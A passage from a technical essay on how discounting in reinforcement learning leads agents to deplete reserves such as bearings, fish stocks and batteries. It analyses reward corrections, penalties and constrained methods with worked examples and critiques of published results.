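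When γ is high, the values of good and bad states can look almost the same. In Rawat's machine-replacement example, the optimal policy earns 0.5 per step on average. At γ = 0.999, the good machine is worth 500.3 and the worn one 499.3. Both values consist almost entirely of the constant 0.5/(1−γ) = 500, but the difference of 1 determines whether to replace the machine. A network that estimates values to within 1% could easily miss that difference.

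*Reward centring* subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning. The two values become 0.33 and −0.67 but still differ by 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent can end the task, the subtraction can change the best policy, because a lower reward per step makes long episodes less attractive.

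Average-reward algorithms go further and drop γ altogether. They learn an average r̄ alongside the values and move V(s) towards

r − r̄ + V(s′)

V(s) then measures how much better or worse starting from s is than the long-run average. In the machine example, the good state is again worth 1 more than the worn one. The algorithm no longer has to estimate a large constant, but noise from intervening rewards remains. It also still passes information about a late cost back one state at a time, unless it uses longer returns as well. An error in r̄ affects every value the agent learns.

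In its genetic-algorithm experiments, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* subtracted a constant from each reward to encourage exploration, which lowers the values by up to 1/(1−γ) times that constant. At γ = 0.99, the shift reduced the running time on the largest problem from 8.6 to 6.0, as much as removing discounting did. Combining the two changes was worse than either alone. The result shows only that deep Q-learning is sensitive to such constants, because the shift was not meant to centre the rewards and the tasks were episodic.

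### Six bearings and one repair crew

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) gives a detailed example of agents that let equipment fail. Its experiments use recorded wear data from six bearings, which last 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps without maintenance. Each episode lasts 8,000 steps. A running bearing costs 1 per step. A repair costs 25 and makes a bearing as good as new, and the single crew can repair one bearing per step. A failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the experiment, and the failed bearing then stays out of service at no further cost.

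The comparison included a planner that looked 20 steps ahead and rejected any plan with a failure. It had no failures and a total cost of 49,176, equivalent to 49 repairs, one more than the minimum needed to keep all six running. The learning agents used deep Q-learning (DQN) and PPO with γ = 0.99, and observed each bearing's remaining life. In another test, Lee and colleagues multiplied the failure cost by ten during training but scored the agents with the original cost. The table gives averages over three training runs.

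| Failure cost | DQN: total cost | DQN: failures | DQN: failures with tenfold penalty | PPO: total cost | PPO: failures | PPO: failures with tenfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

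DQN almost never repaired anything. PPO had fewer failures, especially expensive ones, but it did not improve steadily as the cost rose. The tenfold penalty made no consistent difference to either. Lee and colleagues raised γ to 0.999 only for DQN, which still had six failures at every cost up to 5,000 and 5.3 at a cost of 10,000. Results were similar when repaired bearings had random new lifetimes.

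A better approach was to forbid the agents from doing nothing while any running bearing had less than 25% of its life left. Under this rule, PPO averaged between 0 and 2.3 failures, though usually at a higher total cost, and DQN still had more than four. The rule required some repair but didn't specify which bearing, so an agent could comply by servicing a healthy one.

A simple rule that repaired bearings in critical condition also avoided all failures, but it cost 231,336. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rule's description. Repairing each bearing when it has 25% of its life left takes about 65 repairs and should cost about 49,600, while 231,336 implies more than 7,600 repairs. The planner's large advantage over this rule may therefore be weak evidence of the value of planning.

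### Does discounting explain the failures?

Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting gives the agent little reason to prevent failures. The failures occur hundreds or thousands of steps into an episode, well beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, so preventing them would be worth almost nothing compared with the immediate cost of repair. The researchers call this a plausible heuristic explanation, not a proof, and list other possible causes, including exploration and errors in the network.

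Under the cost model, the explanation does not hold for an optimal agent. A repair takes one step, so the agent can wait until about one step before a bearing fails, however long the bearing lasts. At that point, letting the bearing fail incurs the full failure cost but ends all further costs for that bearing. Repairing it costs 25 immediately and leads to running costs of 1 per step, which add up to about 100 when discounted at γ = 0.99. An optimal agent should therefore repair the bearing whenever the failure cost exceeds about 125, which is true of four of the five failure costs in the study.

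The same comparison gives a much higher threshold when the future counts for more:

| How later costs count | A repair is optimal if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | about 125 |
| γ = 0.999 | about 1,025 to 1,060, depending on the bearing |
| No discounting, 8,000 steps | 5,245 to 7,845, depending on the bearing |

A longer horizon makes repairs less attractive here because it includes more of the running costs that a failure would end. Without discounting, letting all six bearings fail costs 7,534 in running costs plus the cost of six failures. At 5,000 per failure, the total is 37,534, which equals DQN's result and is well below the planner's 49,176. The planner's total is lower only when a failure costs more than about 6,940. By the study's score, never repairing is the best possible policy at the four lower failure costs.

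The reward design may therefore be one cause. It penalizes running a bearing but not the work lost when one stops, so a broken machine can incur the lowest penalty. Average-reward learning, which Lee and colleagues suggest as a future remedy, would make this worse because the average penalty for six broken bearings over an endless run is zero, however large the penalty for each failure.

Another possible cause is how the researchers chose the final agents. They saved a copy every 200 episodes and kept the one with the lowest undiscounted cost. At the four lower failure costs, this would favour a copy that never repaired over one that had learned to repair perfectly. It could also hide any effect of the tenfold penalty. At γ = 0.99, multiplying a failure cost of 100 by ten should change the optimal policy, but the researchers still selected copies by the original cost. At the higher failure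 costs, repairing was already optimal, so a larger penalty would not have changed the optimal policy.

At a failure cost of 10,000, repairing is optimal with either discount factor and without discounting, and the selection rule favours it too. DQN still let more than five bearings fail on average. Neither discounting nor the selection rule can explain this, so DQN must have failed to learn.

Exploration may be part of the reason DQN lets bearings fail in the final test, where it no longer takes random actions. During training, all of its actions are random at first, and 5% are random later. If it picks evenly among the seven options, each bearing gets a random repair about once every 140 steps even at the end of training. The chance of going without one long enough to fail is then 2.5% for the shortest-lived bearing, which lasts 515 steps, and about 1 in 125,000 for the bearing that lasts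 1,637 steps. Random repairs would therefore prevent most of the failures that the agent needs to learn from. A simple test would be to start some training episodes with worn bearings.

The reward is easier to correct. If a failed bearing also cost 1 per step for lost output, failing would no longer save any running costs. A failure cost of 500 would then be enough to make every necessary repair worthwhile at γ = 0.99, at γ = 0.999 and in the undiscounted score.

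## How large a penalty on a low reserve must be

When discounting makes it optimal to drain a reserve, a designer can raise the training discount factor γ, which makes learning harder, or keep γ and penalize the agent for letting the reserve fall. The penalty has to replace the future value that the agent's discounting removes. Here γ* is the higher discount factor that reflects the designer's intended objective, and V* is the optimal value function at γ*.

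### Two shadow prices for the same fish

The shadow price of a reserve, the future value lost by using one more unit now, depends on the discount factor used to calculate it. In the fishery example with γ* = 0.99 for the designer and γ = 0.95 for the agent, when 0.40 of the stock is left in the water, one more unit left behind becomes 1.01 units at the next step. For the designer, that unit is worth 0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 1.00, the same as the reward for catching it now, so the designer would stop fishing there. For the agent, it is worth only 0.95 × 1.01 ≈ 0.96, so the agent keeps fishing.

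The designer's and the agent's shadow prices move apart as the stock falls. When only 0.1 is left, the designer plans to stop fishing for 37 steps. An extra unit of stock grows to about 2.7 units in that time, which is worth 1.88 now when discounted at γ*. The agent plans to catch everything at the next step, so it counts only one step of growth, and its shadow price is 0.99. A correct penalty has to close this gap, but the penalty at a single step doesn't have to close all of it. If the agent expects a penalty at every later step too, those penalties enter its value function and raise its current shadow price.

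### The exact correction

The Bellman equation at the designer's discount factor is

V*(s) = max over a of [ r + γ* · E V*(s′) ]

Since γ* = (γ* − γ) + γ, the same equation can be written as

V*(s) = max over a of [ r + (γ* − γ) · E V*(s′) + γ · E V*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of an agent that discounts by γ and receives the reward

r + (γ* − γ) · V*(s′)

An agent with discount factor γ acts as if it had γ* when the designer adds (γ* − γ) · V*(s′) to its reward. V* solves this agent's Bellman equation, and that solution is unique when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so V* is also its optimal value function. The same actions reach the maximum in both agents' Bellman equations. Cheng and colleagues use this reward with a guess in place of V*, and Pitis's formula for moving future losses into the immediate reward gives the same result.

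The added term is a bonus when V* is positive, but it can equally be a penalty. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the value estimate makes no difference in a task that never ends, so the designer can subtract the value of a full reserve from the estimate. The penalty is then (γ* − γ) times the amount by which the next state's value falls short of a full reserve's.

In the example where a payment of 25 would avert a cost of 1,000 due 500 steps later, an agent with γ = 0.99 counts the cost as 6.6 and doesn't pay. Suppose the designer's γ* is 0.999, which makes the cost count as 606. If the agent skips the payment, the correction charges it 5.5 at the first step, and the charge rises gradually to 9 at the last step before the cost arrives. Discounted at 0.99, these charges add up to 600, and the cost itself adds 6.6, for a total of 606. The first five charges alone add up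 to more than the payment.

The method also works for a designer who wants the highest average reward, which corresponds to γ* = 1. V* is then infinite, but only the differences between states matter, and those stay finite. In Rawat's machine-replacement example, a good machine is worth 1 more than a worn one. An agent with γ = 0.5 never replaces the worn machine. If it receives an extra (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 whenever a step ends with a good machine, the agent values replacing a worn machine at 1.0 and keeping it at 0.7.

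The correction makes the right policy optimal, but the agent's return still doesn't score other policies as the designer would. The corrected return weights a mistake made at step t by γᵗ, while the designer weights it by γ*ᵗ. With γ = 0.95 and γ* = 0.99, those weights are 0.00004 and 0.13 after 200 steps. An algorithm that only maximised the return from the starting state could therefore neglect what happens to the reserve later. Cheng and colleagues require the algorithm to choose well in every state the agent visits, and point out that Q-learning and similar methods do this.

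### Charging for missing fish

In the fishery example, a bonus of 0.04 per unit of fish in the next step's stock makes an agent with γ = 0.95 leave 0.40 in the water, as an agent with γ = 0.99 would. A penalty works equally well if it subtracts 0.04 from the reward at each step for every unit by which the stock after regrowth falls short of 1. The rate of 0.04 is the exact correction for stocks above 0.40, where each extra unit adds 1 to V*.

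When the stock is below 0.40, fish are worth more than 1 each, and the exact charge would be higher, at about 0.075 per unit if the next step's stock were 0.1. The flat charge of 0.04 still produces the right policy from every starting stock, because the agent already stops fishing below 0.40. The charge needs to be most accurate near the stock level where fishing and not fishing are about equally good.

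Any charge c of this kind makes the agent behave as if its discount factor were γ + c:

| Charge per unit of missing stock, at γ = 0.95 | Agent acts as if γ were | Stock left | Catch per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.0077 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.0106 |
| 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.0051 |
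| 0.11 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0 |

A penalty below about 0.0024 does not save the stock, and one above about 0.103 stops fishing. Between 0.04 and 0.06, the catch stays within about 4% of the largest sustainable catch. The right penalty also depends on the agent's discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9 it would be 0.09 instead of 0.04, and at γ = 0.5 it would be 0.49.

The required penalty also depends on when the stock is measured. If the penalty applies to the stock at the start of each step, a harvest affects it only one step later, and the agent discounts it once more. Getting the agent to leave 0.40 then takes a penalty of 0.042 at γ = 0.95 and 0.98 at γ = 0.5. The penalty at γ = 0.5 is twice what is needed when it applies in the same step as the harvest. At γ = 0, no penalty on the starting stock has any effect, because the agent can no longer change that stock when the penalty applies.

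Other reserves need a charge that rises steeply as they run down. When the reward is the logarithm of the amount used, as in one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, the optimal value at γ* is ln(stock)/(1−γ*) plus a constant, so the correction is

(γ* − γ)/(1 − γ*) · ln(next stock)

With the same two discount factors, this is 4 · ln(next stock). If the stock halves, the agent's reward is 2.8 lower at every later step until the stock recovers, however large it was before. The penalty for losing one unit is 4 divided by the stock, so it doubles each time the stock halves. The growth rate affects only the constant, so the designer can set this penalty without knowing the growth rate.

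### Why potential-based shaping cannot replace the charge

A potential-based term can also reward the agent for leaving fish in the water, but it takes the reward back. Suppose the designer sets the potential to k times the stock, for any k. At γ = 0.95, the extra reward is

0.95 · k · (next stock) − k · (current stock)

Leaving one more unit of fish adds 0.95 · k · f′(s) to the reward now. The next step then starts with f′(s) more fish, which reduces the reward at that step by k · f′(s), or 0.95 · k · f′(s) after discounting. The two amounts cancel whether k is 1 or 1,000, so the agent still takes every fish. Such shaping can speed up learning, but it can't make the agent account for later losses that discounting has led it to ignore.

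The cancellation depends on using the agent's own γ in the formula. If the designer uses γ* instead, the extra reward is

γ*Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γ* − γ)Φ(s′) + [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

The bracketed term is ordinary potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy, and the term before it is the correction with Φ as the estimate of V*. With Φ(x) = x and γ* = 0.99, an agent that trains at γ = 0.95 leaves 0.40 in the water. Cheng and colleagues derive this equivalence but prefer to add the correction alone, because it keeps values on the same scale as in the original task. The equivalence also means that if the shaping code and the learning algorithm use different discount factors by mistake, the best policy changes.

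### Charging for a collapse

In the collapse example, the designer has to decide which event triggers the charge. Take the earlier numbers, with a 5% chance of collapse per step under high pressure, a 1% chance of recovery and a safe reward of half r_h. The risky policy is then optimal below γ ≈ 0.956. The value formulas of Barfuss and colleagues, with a penalty added, give the smallest charge that makes caution optimal:

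| The agent pays for | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step it starts in the degraded state | 0.59 r_h | 8.6 r_h | no charge is enough |
| Each step that ends in the degraded state | 0.53 r_h | 4.3 r_h | 9 r_h |
| Each use of high pressure in the prosperous state | 0.24 r_h | 0.43 r_h | 0.45 r_h |

The charges in the first row grow quickly because the agent discounts the penalty too. A collapse leads to about 100 steps in the degraded state on average, so one use of high pressure, with a 5% chance of collapse, leads to about 5 penalised steps on average. After discounting, these count as 0.41 of a step at γ = 0.9 and 0.05 at γ = 0.5. Multiplying these weights by the charges in the first row gives the charges in the last row, 0.24 r_h and 0.43 r_h.

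A longer lead time makes the difference larger. Suppose the collapse came 20 steps after the high pressure that caused it, while the average immediate gain from high pressure stayed at 0.45 r_h. The charge on the degraded state would then have to be about 8.5 r_h at γ = 0.9 and about 9.5 million r_h at γ = 0.5, because the agent also discounts its own loss from the collapse more heavily. A charge on high pressure itself would never have to exceed 0.45 r_h, since that is all the agent gains by using it. The charge should therefore apply while the agent is running the reserve down, not after it has failed. An early charge is also easier to learn from, as Molinghen and Lenaerts found when they delayed a shaping reward by a few steps.

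The drawback of an early penalty is that the designer has to know which actions endanger the reserve, whereas a penalty on the degraded state only requires detecting that the environment has collapsed. Early penalties are easier to design for the fishery, because the stock visibly falls long before it reaches zero.

The penalties in the table are the smallest that change the agent's policy, and the exact correction is larger. At γ* = 0.99, the prosperous state is worth 25.1 r_h more than the degraded one. Each use of high pressure therefore loses an expected 0.99 × 0.05 × 25.1 ≈ 1.24 r_h in future reward and gains an expected 0.45 r_h immediately. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the exact penalty on a step that ends in the degraded state is (0.99 − 0.5) × 25.1 ≈ 12.3 r_h, nearly three times the minimum. The excess is harmless here because the agent has no action more cautious than low pressure.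 In the fishery, a penalty three times too high would stop all fishing.

### Finding the price without knowing V*

The exact correction requires V*, but a designer who had V* would need neither the correction nor a trained agent, because looking one step ahead with V* already gives the best action. The correction is useful in practice only if a rough penalty achieves most of the exact correction's effect, or if the designer can improve the penalty in stages.

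Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that improving it in stages works. Their algorithm starts with any policy and repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's values at γ*, and use them in place of V* in the correction.
2. Find the optimal policy for the corrected reward at the lower γ, and make it the current policy.

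Each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, and better in at least one unless the last was already optimal. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm reaches the optimal policy for γ* after finitely many rounds.

The collapse example needs only one round. At γ* = 0.99, the value of the risky policy is 13.7 r_h higher in the prosperous state than in the degraded one. For an agent with γ = 0.5, this gives a charge of 6.7 r_h for each step that ends in the degraded state. This is about half the exact charge but above the minimum of 4.3 r_h, so the agent switches to caution. One round is also enough in the fishery if the first policy takes every fish. That policy's value is the current stock, which gives the charge of 0.04 per unit.

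Harder problems can take many rounds. Efroni and colleagues show that each round shrinks the largest value error to at most (γ* − γ)/(1 − γ) times its previous size. For γ* = 0.99, this bound is 80% at γ = 0.95 and 98% at γ = 0.5. A shorter horizon makes each round easier but may require more rounds.

Tomar, Efroni and Ghavamzadeh (2019), in *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried the method with neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They used the formula to plan the number of rounds. Cutting the initial error to a tenth at γ* = 0.99 takes about 4 rounds if the agent trains at 0.98, but about 115 if it trains at just under 0.5. With suitable settings, the method did better than the two standard algorithms it was built on, deep Q-learning and TRPO, a policy-based method. Lowering γ without the correction made those algorithms worse. They also found that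 it was better to finish solving each corrected problem before updating the values than to change both together. Their tasks did not specifically test how agents manage reserves.

Many designers already use a version of this correction unintentionally. Tomar and colleagues show that, with minor changes, one of their algorithms becomes generalised advantage estimation, the method PPO uses to assign credit. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that method in effect discounts rewards by a factor of 0.94 per step and adds 0.0495 times the estimated value of the next state to each reward. The estimate comes from the agent's own value network, so if the network has never learned what happens when the reserve runs out, the correction also omits that cost.

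The same weakness limits the two-step algorithm. Its first step still estimates values at γ*, so the data must include late costs, and the noise of a long horizon remains. The algorithm does avoid choosing actions over that horizon while the estimates are still changing.

If the penalty has to be guessed, the direction of the error matters. Cheng and colleagues prefer value estimates that never exceed what the agent could get by taking its best action once and then receiving the estimated value of the next state. The value function of any fixed policy meets this condition. Errors in such an estimate hurt only where it is too low in states that the best policy would visit. An estimate that is too high can draw the agent into states it should avoid. If the data contain no shortages, it is therefore safer to assume a low value for an empty reserve than to let a network extrapolate from full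 ones.

### Learning a reward for a short-sighted agent

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, look for a suitable reward without first estimating V*. They consider episodes of known length T in which the designer wants the highest undiscounted total reward but the agent trains with γ below 1. In their example, one branch gives a reward of 0.5 twice, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The second has the higher total, but an agent with γ below 1/3 chooses the first.

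Two proofs show that a suitable reward exists. The simpler one divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discounting. This is impractical because at γ = 0.99 it multiplies a reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000. The other proof adds a term similar to the exact correction, but this term depends on the current state and the time remaining, not on the action. The agent therefore benefits from a better next state only after reaching it, and at γ = 0 it ignores that benefit.

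A grid with a puddle illustrates their second formula. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 inside the puddle, until the agent reaches a wall. The best total is −6.5, but an agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and gets −11. For discount factors below that threshold, the correction in effect turns a distant benefit into a dense reward. The new rewards rise from state to state on the way to the wall, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward gets there.

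For larger tasks, Tessler and Mannor train a second network to produce the reward. They take pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and train the network to give a higher discounted sum to the stretch with the higher undiscounted total. The agent sees only the network's reward, and both keep learning together. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The scores are undiscounted totals of the original reward, averaged over the best policies from five runs:

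| γ | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |

The learned reward recovered much of the score lost to a shorter horizon at γ = 0.97 and 0.98, but far less at 0.95 and below, although the proof guarantees that a suitable reward exists there too. Scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 730 for the learned reward at γ = 0.97. At γ = 0.99, the gain was 215, but the standard deviations were 246 with the original reward and 141 with the learned one, so five runs each are too few to be sure of an improvement. The learned reward did not help at γ = 1, where the difficulty is unstable learning rather than short-sightedness.

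The comparisons used stretches of at most 100 steps to save computing time, and the network had to extrapolate beyond that. If a reserve takes several hundred steps to run out, many stretches that drain it would look better than those that conserve it, so the network could learn to reward draining it.

### Choosing the reward by its results

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, in work from around 2010, treated the choice of reward as a problem in its own right, which they called the optimal reward problem. The designer has an objective, an agent with fixed limits, such as a short horizon, and a set of rewards to choose from. The best reward is the one that leads this particular agent to the highest score on the designer's objective:

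R* = the R that maximises the designer's score of the agent trained on R

A limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's own objective, because that reward can make up for the agent's limits. For an agent without limits, no reward does better than the objective itself. A reserve penalty used this way corrects for the agent's limits rather than expressing what the designer values, so its size is right only for agents with the same limits.

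This approach avoids the circularity because the designer can try several penalties and compare the results without knowing V*. In the table of fishery charges, for example, a designer who wants the highest long-run catch from an agent limited to γ = 0.95 can find the best charge, 0.05, using only the catch in the last column. In a realistic task, each row would take at least one full training run.

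The designer also has to use long enough runs for scoring. If each charge were scored by the total catch over the first 20 steps from a full stock, a charge of zero would score highest, because taking every fish at once gives the largest catch over that period. Over 100 steps, the best charge would be about 0.04, and it approaches 0.05 only as the runs become much longer.

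## Kinds of reserve penalty and what trained agents did with them

Reserve penalties differ in what they measure and in what the designer has to know beforehand. In the table, x is the level of the reserve, x′ its level at the next step, u the amount used in a step, and c a rate the designer chooses.

| Form | Change to the reward | What the designer needs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per unit used | −c · u at each step | A price per unit | Energy, data storage, battery wear |
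| Charge below a threshold | −c · max(0, m − x) at each step | A minimum level m and a rate | Stocks with a known danger level |
| Value of leftover stock | +v · x at the end only | A price v for the final stock | Tasks divided into days or seasons |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | −λ · cost at each step, with λ adjusted during training | A limit on the average total cost | Limits whose right price is unknown |
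| Remaining budget in the state | The usual reward until the budget runs out, then a fixed penalty | A budget and a record of spending | Fuel or allowances that do not refill |
| Movement towards a set point | D(x) − D(x′), where D measures the distance from the set point | An ideal level for each reserve | Several needs at once, such as food and warmth |

### Charging for each unit used

A flat penalty on use makes the agent skip uses that are worth less than the penalty. If every use is worth the same, the penalty either leaves the agent's behavior unchanged or stops all use. In the fishery example, a penalty of 0.2 per unit of fish lowers the reward for each unit from 1 to 0.8, and an agent with γ = 0.95 still takes the whole stock at once. A penalty above 1 stops all fishing. A flat penalty suits reserves whose uses differ in value, because the right penalty makes the agent keep the reserve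 for the more valuable uses.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning*, use such charges in a simulated planner for a probe orbiting Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Every minute, the probe observes a target, sends data to Earth or waits. Its generator supplies 500 watts, only 50 more than the probe's basic systems need. One observation fills about a twentieth of the data storage, and the probe can send data only during one eight-hour window a day. At each step the agent pays

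100 · (energy used / energy capacity) + 25 · (increase in stored data / storage capacity)

These charges are small compared with the rewards. Under the published settings, observing the least valuable kind of target earns 30 and incurs about 1.7 in charges if the probe does not have to turn. Sending the data to Earth earns another 25 and incurs about 5.8. The charges therefore matter mainly when the agent's options are close in value.

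Li and colleagues trained the agent with both charges raised or lowered by 20% and tested each version on the same 20 simulated missions of ten days, with 50 targets a day. They scored every version with the original reward:

| Energy and storage charges | Score per day | Targets completed | Average peak storage use | Smallest energy margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 1,331.4 | 61.3% | 93% | 210 Wh |
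| As designed | 1,324.5 | 60.7% | 86% | 246 Wh |
| 20% higher | 1,297.6 | 59.5% | 80% | 304 Wh |

Higher reserve penalties left more energy and storage free but led to fewer observations. Each row comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance. The same test suggests that the effect on the reserves is real, because changing the reserve penalties moved the energy margin by 36 and 58 Wh, while a 20% change to a tiny penalty for waiting, which should hardly matter, moved it by at most 6 Wh. The effect on the score is less clear, because lowering the reserve penalties raised it by only 0.5%, and scores varied by about 0.8% between training runs in a separate test with 30 targets a day.

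Every run in the study used the charges and a γ of 0.99. With one-minute steps, that γ gives an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and a storage shortage ten hours away has a weight of only 0.002. The charges may compensate for this short horizon, but testing this would require agents trained without them at both 0.99 and a higher γ. The main result compares learning methods rather than rewards. At 50 targets a day, the new method scored 19% more than the next-best learning method.

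A separate rule, called an *action mask*, also protects the reserves by removing any action that would take energy or storage past a safety margin, so the charges only affect how close the agent comes to the limit. With the lower charges, it came within 10 Wh of the 200 Wh energy margin. The mask also changes what the agent learns. Before the mask filtered its choices, the agent trained with it preferred a forbidden action 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained without it. Forbidden actions include observing through cloud as well as using too much energy or storage. An agent trained with a mask never experiences what the mask prevents, so it may depend on the mask later.

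*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (Ou, Razzaque and colleagues, 2026) simulates a workplace with 25 chargers, where parked electric cars can send power back to the grid. The cars' batteries are the reserve, and here too the reward discourages excessive use of it. The reward also penalises carbon emissions, wasted renewable energy and unmet charging requests. With wind power equal to half the daily charging load, the trained agent cut emissions by up to 87% compared with uncontrolled charging. This comparison is between whole charging strategies, so it does not isolate the effect of discouraging discharge.

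### Charging when the reserve is low

A threshold penalty, unlike a penalty on every missing unit, does not need an exact rate. Suppose the designer of the fishery wants an agent with γ = 0.95 to leave 0.40 of the stock in the water, which regrows to 0.412 by the next step. If the agent loses c for each unit by which the next stock falls short of 0.412, any c above about 0.04 works. Leaving fish is then worth more than catching them until the next stock reaches the threshold, and the agent catches any surplus because doing so carries no penalty. With a penalty on every missing unit, a rate above about 0.10 would stop fishing altogether. The designer still has to know the right threshold, and the agent keeps no margin above it.

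Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, use a threshold-based score in a small economic model. The "Doughnut" is a picture of sustainability in which an economy meets people's needs without exceeding environmental limits. The model has an environmental stock that regrows only above a critical level, and a social indicator with its own minimum. For each indicator, let v be its average over a simulation minus its threshold. If both v's are positive, the score is their weighted average. Otherwise only the negative ones count:

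score = w₁ · min(v₁, 0) + w₂ · min(v₂, 0)

A surplus in one indicator does not offset a deficit in the other. With equal weights, for example, an environmental surplus of 0.3 and a social deficit of 0.1 would average +0.1, but the score is −0.05.

A Q-learning agent then moves around a 10 × 10 grid of settings for consumption and efficiency, receiving the score of each setting it enters. Vrizzi and O'Neill trained it at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 and show the two policies as arrows on the grid. They say γ plays a key role because the path to good settings is long and the scores near the start don't show which way to go. The arithmetic supports this, since a reward eight moves away has a weight of 0.004 at γ = 0.5 and 0.17 at γ = 0.8. They give no success rates or total scores to compare the two policies.

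The experiment also provides little evidence about depletion, because the agent never draws down the environmental stock as it moves. Each setting's score already summarises a whole simulation, including any collapse, so the immediate reward includes the long-run damage. γ therefore determines how far the agent will travel across the grid to reach a better setting, not how much of a stock it will save. It is also unclear whether the threshold rule changed the agent's choices, because no run used an ordinary average instead.

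Some designers apply a single fixed penalty when the reserve runs out. In *Electric Bus Charging Schedules Relying on Real Data-Driven Targets* (2025), the agent pays for electricity at each step. If the battery cannot support the rest of the bus's operating period, the episode ends and the agent receives a fixed penalty. The best penalty was typically 5 to 10 times the charging cost of one step. Smaller penalties risked flat batteries, and larger ones led to unnecessary charging. The penalty must also exceed the charging costs that the agent avoids when the episode ends. Otherwise the agent gets a better total reward by letting the battery run flat, as with the bearings that incurred no further costs once they failed.

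A penalty can also begin at a physical limit. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) combines trading income with a cost for battery wear and a weighted penalty for requests that would take the battery outside its permitted range. The wear cost applies whenever the battery is in use. The penalty is zero for requests within the range, so it discourages impossible requests but gives the agent no direct reason to save energy for later.

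### Valuing what is left at the end

When training episodes stop at a fixed time, the designer can put a price on the stock that remains. The fishery example shows how sensitive the result can be. With γ = 0.99 and a value of v per unit of final stock, the agent's last harvest leaves the amount s at which

0.99 · v · f′(s) = 1

At v = 0.96, the agent leaves nothing. At v = 1, it leaves 0.40, the same as in an endless task, and at v = 1.07 it does not fish at all on the last step. The range is narrow because every fish is worth exactly 1 when caught. Diminishing rewards would make the response more gradual.

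A final value does not fix a short horizon. At γ = 0.95, fish left in the water lose at least 0.25% of their discounted value per step, so after 100 steps each is worth at most 0.78v. Unless v is above 1.28, the agent takes every fish on the first step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, v would have to exceed 12. The designer can avoid this by raising γ as well, or by penalizing missing stock throughout the episode.

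The Titan planner might benefit from such a term. It trains on 24-hour episodes, and its reward doesn't include the energy or free storage left at the end of the day, although Li and colleagues test it on missions of up to 100 days. With 50 targets a day, it completed 60.7% of them over 10 days and 57.5% over 100. Li and colleagues attribute declines like this to the accumulating effects of chance events and resource changes. Training the planner with a reward term for final reserves would test whether the lack of one also contributes to the decline.

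Battery studies show how designers handle the end of an episode in practice:

- The agent in *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (2026) learns to charge a battery quickly without damaging it. Its reward includes penalties for harm to the battery and an extra term at the end of each charge. At γ = 0.995, its total reward rose from about −250 to about −100 over the first 600 of 2,000 training episodes. A rising total shows that the agent learned, but not which term was responsible.
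- *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) relies on a longer horizon instead. Its agent decides when a business should charge and discharge a battery as electricity prices change during the day. The paper chooses γ = 0.999 because a reward 96 steps away then keeps 91% of its weight, compared with 38% at 0.99, and warns that lower values can favour short-term decisions. This is a reason for the choice rather than a measurement of how a policy trained at 0.99 would behave.

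### Constraints with a learned price

A designer may know how much of a cost is acceptable without knowing what to charge for it. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises its return subject to a limit on a separate cost:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γ_lᵗ · lₜ ] ≤ d

Here lₜ is the cost at step t, such as fuel burned, and is never negative. The limit d is the budget, and γ_l is the discount factor for the cost.

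The usual method turns the limit into a penalty weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent learns from the reward r − λl, while the algorithm raises λ when the average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget. If λ settles, it is the budget's shadow price, the return that one more unit of budget would bring. In the fishery example, suppose the agent has γ = 0.95 and the designer requires an average stock of at least 0.41 after regrowth. If the cost is the amount of missing stock, λ rises from zero and settles at about 0.04. The exact correction gave the same charge, but here the designer has to specify only the stock.

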